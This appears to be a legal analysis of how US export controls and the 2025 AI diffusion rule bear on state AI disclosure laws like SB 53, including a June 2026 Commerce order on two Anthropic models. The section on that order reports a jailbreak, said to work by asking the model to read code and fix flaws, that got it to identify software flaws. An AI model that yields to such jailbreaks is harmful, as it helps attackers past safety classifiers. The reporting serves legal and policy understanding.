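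While the transcript stays private, the developer could probably show the controlled parts to a German colleague without a licence, because Germany belongs to the Australia Group, but would probably need a licence to show them to a Brazilian employee in San Francisco. If the developer posted the transcript publicly, the EAR would treat it as published, although the ITAR could still apply if someone had modified the pathogen for military use. No state law requires the developer to post the transcript, and publishing working instructions for a dangerous pathogen would be reckless even if the export rules allowed it.

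### Hacking tools

The EAR have entries for "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device runs. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain the entries as follows.

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes |
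| 4D001.a | Software specially designed or modified to develop or produce the items in 4A005 and 4D004 |
| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using the items in the first three rows |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |

None of these entries covers the intrusion software itself. BIS treats exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) as EAR99, although the ITAR may cover those made for military use. BIS also does not control information about the discovery of a flaw, so a system card can report that a model found 20 flaws in a web browser without disclosing anything in the table. Unpublished know-how for writing exploits does fall under 4E001.c, so a developer faces tighter limits on sending it to a colleague abroad than on sending a finished exploit.

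Tests of hacking ability often connect a model to a program that lets it run code and attack a practice target. A general-purpose model that can write exploits is probably not "specially designed" to generate them. A program built solely to have a model generate and deliver exploits comes closer to what 4D004 controls. A system card can safely mention such a program in a sentence, but its unpublished source code or detailed design might need a licence. In BIS's view, running testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, even when the client is overseas.

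The two technology entries exclude "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". According to the preamble to the Commerce Department's cyber rule, the United States negotiated this exclusion with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2016 and 2017, after comments on an earlier proposal. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can resolve it. If a developer's model finds a flaw in a German company's product, the developer can send the exploit and an unpublished explanation of how it works to that company or to the organisers of a "bug bounty", a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

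The exclusion depends on who receives the information and why. It does not apply to a foreign evaluator who wants the explanation only to judge the model's ability, because that evaluator is not responsible for fixing the flaw. It also does not cover teaching a foreign organisation to attack other people's systems. A separate licence exception permits many other transfers, but BIS generally requires a licence when the recipient is a government body in certain countries, even for vulnerability disclosure. The current eCFR text makes allowance for some of those countries' national incident-response teams.

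A public system card does not need the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure, because the EAR do not cover published information. But most readers could not fix a flaw the card describes, and some might exploit it, so a developer has good reason to wait for a repair before publishing the details.

### Chips and the security of weights

Some developers name the chips they used to train a model, although the state laws do not require this. ECCN 3A090 covers the most advanced AI chips, and 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing them. A chip's name, the number of chips in a data centre and the amount of computation in a training run would not help a manufacturer make such a chip.

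A developer that designs its own chips has more to protect, because its unpublished circuit layouts could fall under 3E001 even if they did not explain the design. BIS calls engineering drawings "build-to-print technology" if a capable manufacturer can make an item from them without learning the design methods, and it counts them as production technology. A safety report doesn't need to include such drawings. BIS changed its rules on chip design and manufacture in November 2026, so a lawyer classifying unusual hardware detail would need to check the latest entry.

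A developer can describe in its framework how it secures model weights without disclosing controlled technology. For example, it can say that it encrypts unreleased weights, limits who can copy them and watches for unusual transfers. A detailed, unpublished design for an encryption system could fall under 5E002, the entry for encryption technology, but the framework does not need to include one.

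The EAR also restrict some transfers of "access information", which BIS defines as information, such as passwords and decryption keys, that gives access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. A company that knowingly uses a key to release a controlled file may need the same authorisation as it would to send the file. A developer would keep its passwords out of a public framework anyway, since anyone who read them might be able to steal the weights.

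### Nuclear information

Nuclear test results mainly raise questions under other federal rules. The Commerce Control List refers readers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for many nuclear materials and pieces of equipment, and to the Department of Energy for some technology, such as methods of separating lithium isotopes. It leaves certain reactor equipment for ships and spacecraft to the ITAR. BIS still controls some materials and equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and technology for them.

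Publishing a model's score on a test of nuclear knowledge is unlikely to cause problems under any of these rules, but publishing a sample answer might. The EAR's exclusion for published information would not determine what the other agencies allow, so the developer would have to check each agency's rules before publishing the answer.

### Information that is sensitive but may not be controlled

The government can also keep information secret even if it would not help anyone make a listed item. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency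 (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to consider whether their staff will need security clearances. If officials share a classified score with a developer, secrecy law would stop the developer from publishing it, even though the same score from the developer's own test would usually be outside the EAR. The order does not classify companies' own tests, so a developer can still publish its own results if it does not draw on the classified material.

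The part of the order that creates this process does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or publishing AI models, but it leaves BIS's separate powers over exports in place. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that ten days later, BIS directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to some of their findings about cryptography. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*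 (2026), dated 5 December, announced the restrictions and new safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but did not announce a pause.

Neither an NSA request nor a company's decision to limit access creates a licence requirement under the EAR, but the findings may still be controlled as technology for "cryptanalytic" functions, those that break encryption. BIS's cyber FAQs place such technology under ECCN 5E002. An unpublished method that a programmer could turn into code-breaking software might well fit that entry. If it does, either company could make a deemed export by showing the method to a foreign employee. A bare statement that a model had found a weakness would not fit, even if officials preferred the company to keep quiet about it.

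Anthropic had published other cryptography results on 30 November. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) describes four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One of the papers presents a new attack. Anyone can read that paper, so the EAR do not control the method it describes. Britain's cybersecurity agency treats the papers as separate from the unpublished discoveries, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). In a transparency report, either company could say that its model had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use without describing the method.

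## Did the 2025 AI diffusion rule cover anything that states require developers to publish?

The 2025 AI diffusion rule did not cover anything that states require developers to publish. Its entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091, controlled the weights of some closed models, and no state requires developers to publish weights. BIS did not extend the entry to documents about a model, its test results or its training methods. The rule formally stayed in force for more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, so a large developer was subject to both, even though BIS had said it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

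The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration and published it in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 (90 FR 4544). Most of the rule dealt with chips. It required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could buy.

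### What the entry for model weights covered

The entry's heading contained the entire control: "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations.'" BIS defined a parameter as "any value learned during training" and noted that people also call parameters model weights. It defined operations as the mathematical steps of the main training run and of any later training, such as fine-tuning, excluding data collection and preparation.

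A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would presume against granting one if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, which included Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. For recipients based in those places, a licence exception often removed the need to apply. BIS also exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country, so an Indian engineer with a permanent job at a San Francisco laboratory could work with the weights without a licence.

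People abroad could still use a controlled model through a website or a programming interface, because BIS placed no new restrictions on that access. BIS was trying to control where copies of the weights were kept.

Two groups of models fell outside the entry. One was open-weight models, in line with the general exclusion for published information. BIS knew of no open-weight model at the time that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If somebody trained an open model further and kept the result private, the new weights also stayed outside, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry is the binding text.)

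The other group was closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights when better ones were free. To apply this exclusion, a developer had to know how many training operations it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations was not controlled. BIS added that this number should not fall as training methods improved, so that a model would not become controlled again merely because somebody had found a more efficient way to train. The developer could determine whether its model was excluded from guidance or official technical opinions, if the government had issued any, or ask BIS to classify the model.

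The entry also covered weights made abroad, because BIS can extend the EAR to foreign products made with controlled American technology. Here BIS extended them to weights that met the terms of 4E091 and were produced on advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR. For example, a company in Abu Dhabi that trained a large closed model on such chips in its own data centre would have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil, even if it had later fine-tuned them on ordinary hardware. This extension covered more developers, but it still controlled only the weights.

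### Did it reach documents, test results or training methods?

Most of what a developer writes about a model contains no learned values. The number of parameters does not reveal the value of any of them. Engineers choose settings such as the number of layers before training starts, so the model does not learn those. Evaluators measure benchmark scores after training. An unusually detailed research report might print a few actual weights, which are parameters, but they would fall outside the entry once the developer had published them.

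The Commerce Control List often controls a product in one entry and the know-how for making it in another. In Category 4, the know-how entry is 4E001, and its paragraph a covers technology for the development, production or use of listed equipment and software. BIS put model weights in an E entry, for technology, rather than classing them as equipment or software, so 4E001.a did not cover the know-how for producing them.

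BIS describes AI models as software programs in its introduction to the rule, and it could have listed the weights as software, under the letter D. If it had, unpublished training methods might have fallen under 4E001.a, to the extent that they were "required" for producing the controlled weights. A developer could still have published those methods without a licence, but it would have had to be much more careful about showing a draft to a foreign evaluator.

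Paragraph a covers technology for the computers that developers use to train models, such as an unpublished design for an advanced AI server. BIS left out technology for the "use" of those servers, so an account of how a developer ran its training cluster was generally outside the paragraph too.

BIS wrote that it concentrated on weights because model architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, and a foreign adversary who obtained them could not use the model without the weights. Training new weights would take thousands of advanced chips, which BIS was controlling separately. This argument is weaker for training methods, which BIS also did not list. BIS noted in its introduction that private improvements in these methods had let closed developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, so stolen methods would have been useful to a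 rival that already had chips.

Private training methods do come up in the rule's security conditions. A company relying on the licence exception could send weights abroad only if the facility storing them met three sets of conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces:

- **Buildings and systems.** The data centre had to meet a strict federal security standard and have an outside assessor certify this every year. Its server areas could have no windows. It needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
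- **The weights themselves.** The operator had to keep them on devices that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If somebody could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-defined interface there.
- **Staff.** The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access and run a programme to detect insider threats.

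The conditions on buildings and systems required the data centre to give its highest security rating to model weights and to "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training". This requirement covered how a data centre had to guard private information. It did not require anyone to keep information private, and a technique that the developer had chosen to publish in a report would no longer need guarding. In AGORA's copy, the conditions end with an exemption saying that nothing in them was to prevent the intentional publication of "model weights, data, or code". That list leaves out written descriptions of techniques, but it would be odd if a developer could publish the weights and not a description of how it had trained them.

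These conditions also allowed developers to describe, in the frameworks that states require, how they secure unreleased weights. The federal government had published measures of this kind in the Federal Register, so a general description revealed very little.

| Information | Must developers publish it under state law? | Did 4E091 control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model above the threshold | No | Yes, unless the model was weaker than the best open one |
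| Weights of an open model | No, but the developer chooses to | No |
| Number of parameters and amount of training data | No | No |
| Training methods | No | No |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Yes, for large developers | No |
| How the developer secures its weights | Yes, for large developers | No |

### The two thresholds compared

SB 53 and 4E091 are less alike than their shared figure of 10²⁶ operations suggests. BIS used computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. It explained that controlling weights from smaller training runs would achieve little because they were already in use around the world. It also said that government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. BIS wrote that it would consider better measures if they appeared.

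| | ECCN 4E091 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations or more | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Kind of model | Any AI model | General-purpose models |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Training of another model that generated the data | Sometimes counts | Does not count |
| Open-weight models | Outside | Covered |
| Closed models weaker than the best open one | Outside | Covered |
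| What follows for the developer | Needs permission to send the weights abroad | Must publish and report safety information |

The exclusions matter much more than the difference between "10²⁶ or more" and "more than 10²⁶," which would affect only a developer that hit the number exactly. BIS's own introduction also uses "more than." As open models improved, the federal entry would have excluded a growing number of closed models that SB 53 would still have covered.

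BIS gives the usual way to estimate training operations in the technical notes to 4E091, using a simple model with N parameters. To process one piece of training data, the computer multiplies and adds once for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many, or 4N. Each piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and D pieces take 6 × N × D. For a language model, a piece of data is a token, which is a word or part of a word.

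Suppose a developer trains a closed, general-purpose model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

This is 20% above both thresholds. The developer would have needed a licence or an exception to send the weights abroad, unless an open model was already better. In California, it would also have to publish a transparency report about the model. The report could give all three numbers in the calculation without disclosing any of the 500 billion weights that 4E091 controlled.

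With 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ operations, below both thresholds. If the developer then spent 2 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above both thresholds again.

The federal and state counts can also lead to different results. Suppose the company used the same 30 trillion tokens without the fine-tuning, but a fifth of the training used unpublished text generated by one of its older closed models, which had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. BIS added the older model's training to the total whenever such text accounted for more than a tenth of the operations, so the federal count would be at least 1.4 × 10²⁶, while the count under SB 53 would still be 9 × 10²⁵. The company would have needed permission to export the weights, but this model would not have made it a frontier developer in California.

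The formula also overstates the total for many recent models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 500-billion-parameter model used 100 billion for each token, training on 40 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below both thresholds. Both laws count the operations the developer carried out, so the total parameter count is not enough to tell whether a model is covered.

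### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. In the web version of the release, Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF it had "initiated" one. Neither version removed anything from the Code of Federal Regulations, because an agency has to issue another rule to do that.

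BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' blog post *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The post quotes BIS's stated plan to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule. The plan did not identify the portions, so developers could not tell from it whether BIS would rescind 4E091. On 13 March, the budget office announced that BIS had withdrawn the draft, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

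Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the rescission counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast way to reject them. GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, on 12 May 2026.

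GAO treated the planned rescission and the refusal to enforce separately. The rescission was unfinished, so Congress had nothing to review yet. GAO wrote that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completes the rescission. Commerce had acknowledged in its January reply to GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

GAO concluded, however, that Commerce's policy of not enforcing the diffusion rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because the policy applied to every exporter and in practice suspended all of the diffusion rule's licensing requirements. GAO contrasted the policy with a Justice Department memo about prosecuting illegal entry, which had changed the government's priorities but not people's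 legal obligations.

GAO cannot order BIS to enforce a regulation, and BIS did not start enforcing this one. But companies' lawyers now had a formal opinion that the rule was still law and that a required step had been skipped in adopting the policy of not enforcing it. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". Miller & Chevalier, also a law firm, reported in mid-2026 that BIS was still not enforcing the rule and had not formally rescinded it. The eCFR text from August 2026 contains the licence exception for weights under 4E091.

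The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, through an interim final rule that took effect on publication. BIS wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced" and that it was formalising the rescission announced in May 2025. Morrison Foerster confirms the removal of 4E091. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips, neither of which controls model weights.

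A developer that relied on press releases could easily have missed the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement of 15 November, discusses chips and data centres and does not mention the diffusion rule or model weights. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.)

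### What the overlap meant for developers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and 4E091 remained in the regulations until 19 November, so the two overlapped for a little over ten and a half months. A developer could comply with both throughout that period by publishing its framework and transparency reports under SB 53 and either keeping its model weights in the United States or exporting them under a licence or an exception. Even if BIS had enforced the rule strictly, 4E091 would not have required the developer to leave anything out of its public documents.

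The remaining legal risk comes from moving model weights. Removing the entry did not necessarily wipe out earlier violations. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for breaking a wartime price regulation that the government had since revoked. The general federal time limit for civil penalty cases and most criminal prosecutions is five years, so if a company exported controlled weights without permission on 18 November 2026, the government could in principle bring a case until November 2031, under a different president.

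Suppose that in March 2026 a San Francisco developer gave a copy of the 500-billion-parameter model's weights to an Indian cloud company in Mumbai, and that no open model was as good. India was not one of the 18 partners, so the licence exception did not apply, and BIS would have presumed against granting a licence. Sharing the weights without one would formally have broken the rule. Publishing a transparency report about the same model that month would not have, even though people in Mumbai could read it. Giving a copy of the weights to a short-term foreign contractor in San Francisco could also have broken the rule, because the exemption for deemed exports covered only permanent regular employees. Showing an outside evaluator only the test results would not have been a violation.

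The government would find it very hard to win a case over the Mumbai transfer. The developer could answer a charge of wilful violation by pointing to the responsible department's public statement that it would not enforce the rule. Even in a civil case, a court might well find it unfair to punish a company for relying on that statement. The government's best answer would be the GAO decision, which put companies on notice that the rule was still law, but it did so only from 12 May 2026 and would not help much with a transfer made in March. BIS restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, while 4E091 was still on the list, but it says it never enforced the diffusion rule against anyone.

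Developers that sent large closed models abroad between May 2025 and November 2026 still have good reason to keep records of where the weights went, who could access them and how many operations the training took. The number of operations could determine whether 4E091 applied, since it never covered models trained with fewer than 10²⁶.

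## What did the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models change?

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. The order did not stop Anthropic from publishing documents about them, but its legal theory matters for state disclosure laws. Commerce treated a whole AI model as a controlled item and use of that model over the internet as an export, and BIS had taken neither position before.

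### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both models have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra classifiers. These are separate AI systems that detect risky requests about subjects such as hacking or biology and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners who defend important software. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

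At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

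The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign engineers could work with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not with Fable 5, the version built for the public.

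On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had in effect accepted a federal reporting duty that Congress never enacted. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

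### The jailbreak behind the order

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. His letter was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In his account, the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, and officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

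Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws it had found were few, minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested did the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

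These comparisons come from Anthropic, which has a large commercial interest in the result, and they cover only one jailbreak. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. It had also disclosed in its launch announcement that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress in a short test towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials therefore had some reason to worry about the model, even if the Amazon report was weak evidence of danger. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work.

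### The two legal grounds

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for particular buyers in China, and often followed them with a broader public rule. A letter that covered every foreign person in the world was unprecedented.

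One of the provisions Lutnick cited, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS send a company this kind of letter, requiring a licence for specific exports of an item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern, but the law firm knows of no precedent for using this ground against every foreign person regardless of country. The government could answer that users would evade a ban limited to China and Russia by hiding where they are. That might justify stricter identity checks, but it hardly explains why a Canadian employee in San Francisco needed a licence.

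The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. This provision suits a worldwide order better because it does not depend on military intelligence in particular countries. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that they understood section 4817 to require before it identified the models as an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether other developers would receive letters.

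Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter.

Kessler's answer works reasonably well for section 744.22(b), but it does not address the members' point about section 4817, which concerns how the government identifies an emerging technology. Commerce could have avoided that objection by relying on section 744.22(b) alone, but it would then have had to defend a worldwide ban under a rule about military intelligence in a few countries.

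### Is a model itself a controlled item?

Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even ECCN 4E091 covered only weights. Under the EAR's definition, technology must also be needed to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its dangerous outputs and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect the foreign employees who handle them, including some of the people best placed to fix a jailbreak.

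Users receive a model's outputs, which can contain controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular outputs. It adds that outputs the model has not yet generated resemble "potential access" to technology, which BIS has said is not a release.

Commerce could also classify a model as software. That would help it control copies sent abroad but not access by foreign staff in California, because the deemed export rule excludes object code. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might then have invoked the exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was widely available. This defence is weak because letting the public use a closed-weight model does not publish it.

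### Is using a model over the internet an export?

BIS had considered cloud services in three advisory opinions, its written answers to companies asking how the EAR apply to their business. In the earliest, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, so the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. It would still need to check the rules before sending an unpublished manual, and it could not knowingly help anyone develop missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

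In its 2011 opinion, BIS decided that a foreign national does not receive a deemed export of customers' data merely by maintaining the cloud provider's servers that hold it, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence.

The last opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014), comes closest to the Fable 5 case. A company asked about customers who use all of a program's features on its servers without downloading it. BIS replied that "there is no export of software", even if the program is controlled encryption software and the user is a foreign government, but added that there "may be export of technology in this context".

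A person in Berlin who used Fable 5 sent a prompt to Anthropic's servers and got an answer back. Under the 2014 reasoning, Anthropic had not exported the model. It might have exported technology if the answer contained any, but that would be a reason to control only such answers. Lutnick's order also covered requests for answers that contained none, such as poems and recipes.

The opinions do not settle the matter, because BIS wrote in 2009 that different facts could lead to different duties. The customers in that case brought their own data and ran fixed programs, while a frontier model can supply know-how that its user lacks. Commerce might also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay replies that the EAR do not treat giving a foreign national object code as a deemed export, even though a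 skilled programmer can sometimes work back from it to source code.

BIS can change its position on remote access, but a private letter to one company is a poor way to do it. Mayer Brown reports that all three opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June, and companies across the industry relied on them.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the order. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. It is modest evidence, weaker than BIS's own opinions, because Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

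### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, which had built its litigation software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington to have the order vacated (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which the sanctions statute protects.

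The press does not appear to have reported a ruling. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the government a strong argument that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that a defendant normally cannot end a case by stopping the disputed conduct while remaining free to resume it, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option. Unless a court rules on the theory, other developers have to plan without knowing whether it is lawful.

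### Later releases and rules

OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in late June at the government's request, without a published order. Kessler told the House hearing in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. That process is only partly voluntary, since BIS can back it with an is-informed letter. Kessler also expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models.

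Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method. BIS could place models with specified abilities in its temporary 0Y521 series of ECCNs, so every developer would know which abilities concern the government. BIS did not do this in its November 2026 rule on chips.

Anthropic has since released successors to both models. Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, but Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November and is available through Anthropic and the main cloud companies.

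Some members of Congress want more formal powers. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their models in an emergency. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days.

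### Could a developer under such an order still meet its state duties?

Mayer Brown, Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay do not discuss state disclosure laws, so the answers here are inferences from the wording of the order and SB 53.

Anthropic could still post a transparency report. Lutnick restricted exports of "the Mythos or Fable models", and a report describing a model does not give anyone the model. The exclusion for published information would also protect the report.

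Anthropic evidently read the order this way. It had published its system card of more than 300 pages on 9 June, and the card's changelog lists corrections dated 25 June, while the order was in force. One changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low". Much of the card corresponds to what SB 53 requires, including intended uses, restrictions on use, risk assessments and the work of outside testers. Anthropic also discussed the jailbreak publicly on the night it received the letter. This doesn't prove that BIS agreed with Anthropic's reading, but nothing in the quoted parts of the order suggests that it disagreed.

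An order that came before a launch would cause less of a problem, because SB 53 requires the report only when a developer deploys a model. If the developer then launched the model only for Americans, it would have to publish the report, and people in other countries could read about a model they were not allowed to use.

Foreign employees could help with the report, within limits. Suppose a German evaluator on a work visa was drafting the biology section in San Francisco on 15 June. She could summarise scores her team had measured before the order, provided her notes contained no controlled technology. If a score looked wrong, an American colleague or one with a green card would have to rerun the test, because running it herself would give her access to the model.

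| Task | Allowed without a licence between 12 and 26 June? |
|---|---|
| Post or correct a transparency report | Yes |
| Tell California officials about the model's abilities or an incident | Yes, unless the answer contains controlled technology and the official is a foreign person |
| Let an official who is a US citizen try the model | Yes |
| Let a foreign employee write from existing test results | Yes, if the results contain no controlled technology |
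| Let a foreign employee or a British testing institute run new tests | No |

Reporting deadlines could cause more trouble than publication. If Anthropic had discovered a critical safety incident involving Fable 5 on 14 June, its report to California would have been due on 29 June, the day before Lutnick withdrew the order. Its foreign engineers could not have used Fable 5 to investigate in that time. Anthropic could still have met the deadline, since SB 53 requires only a few basic facts, but its report might have been less informative.

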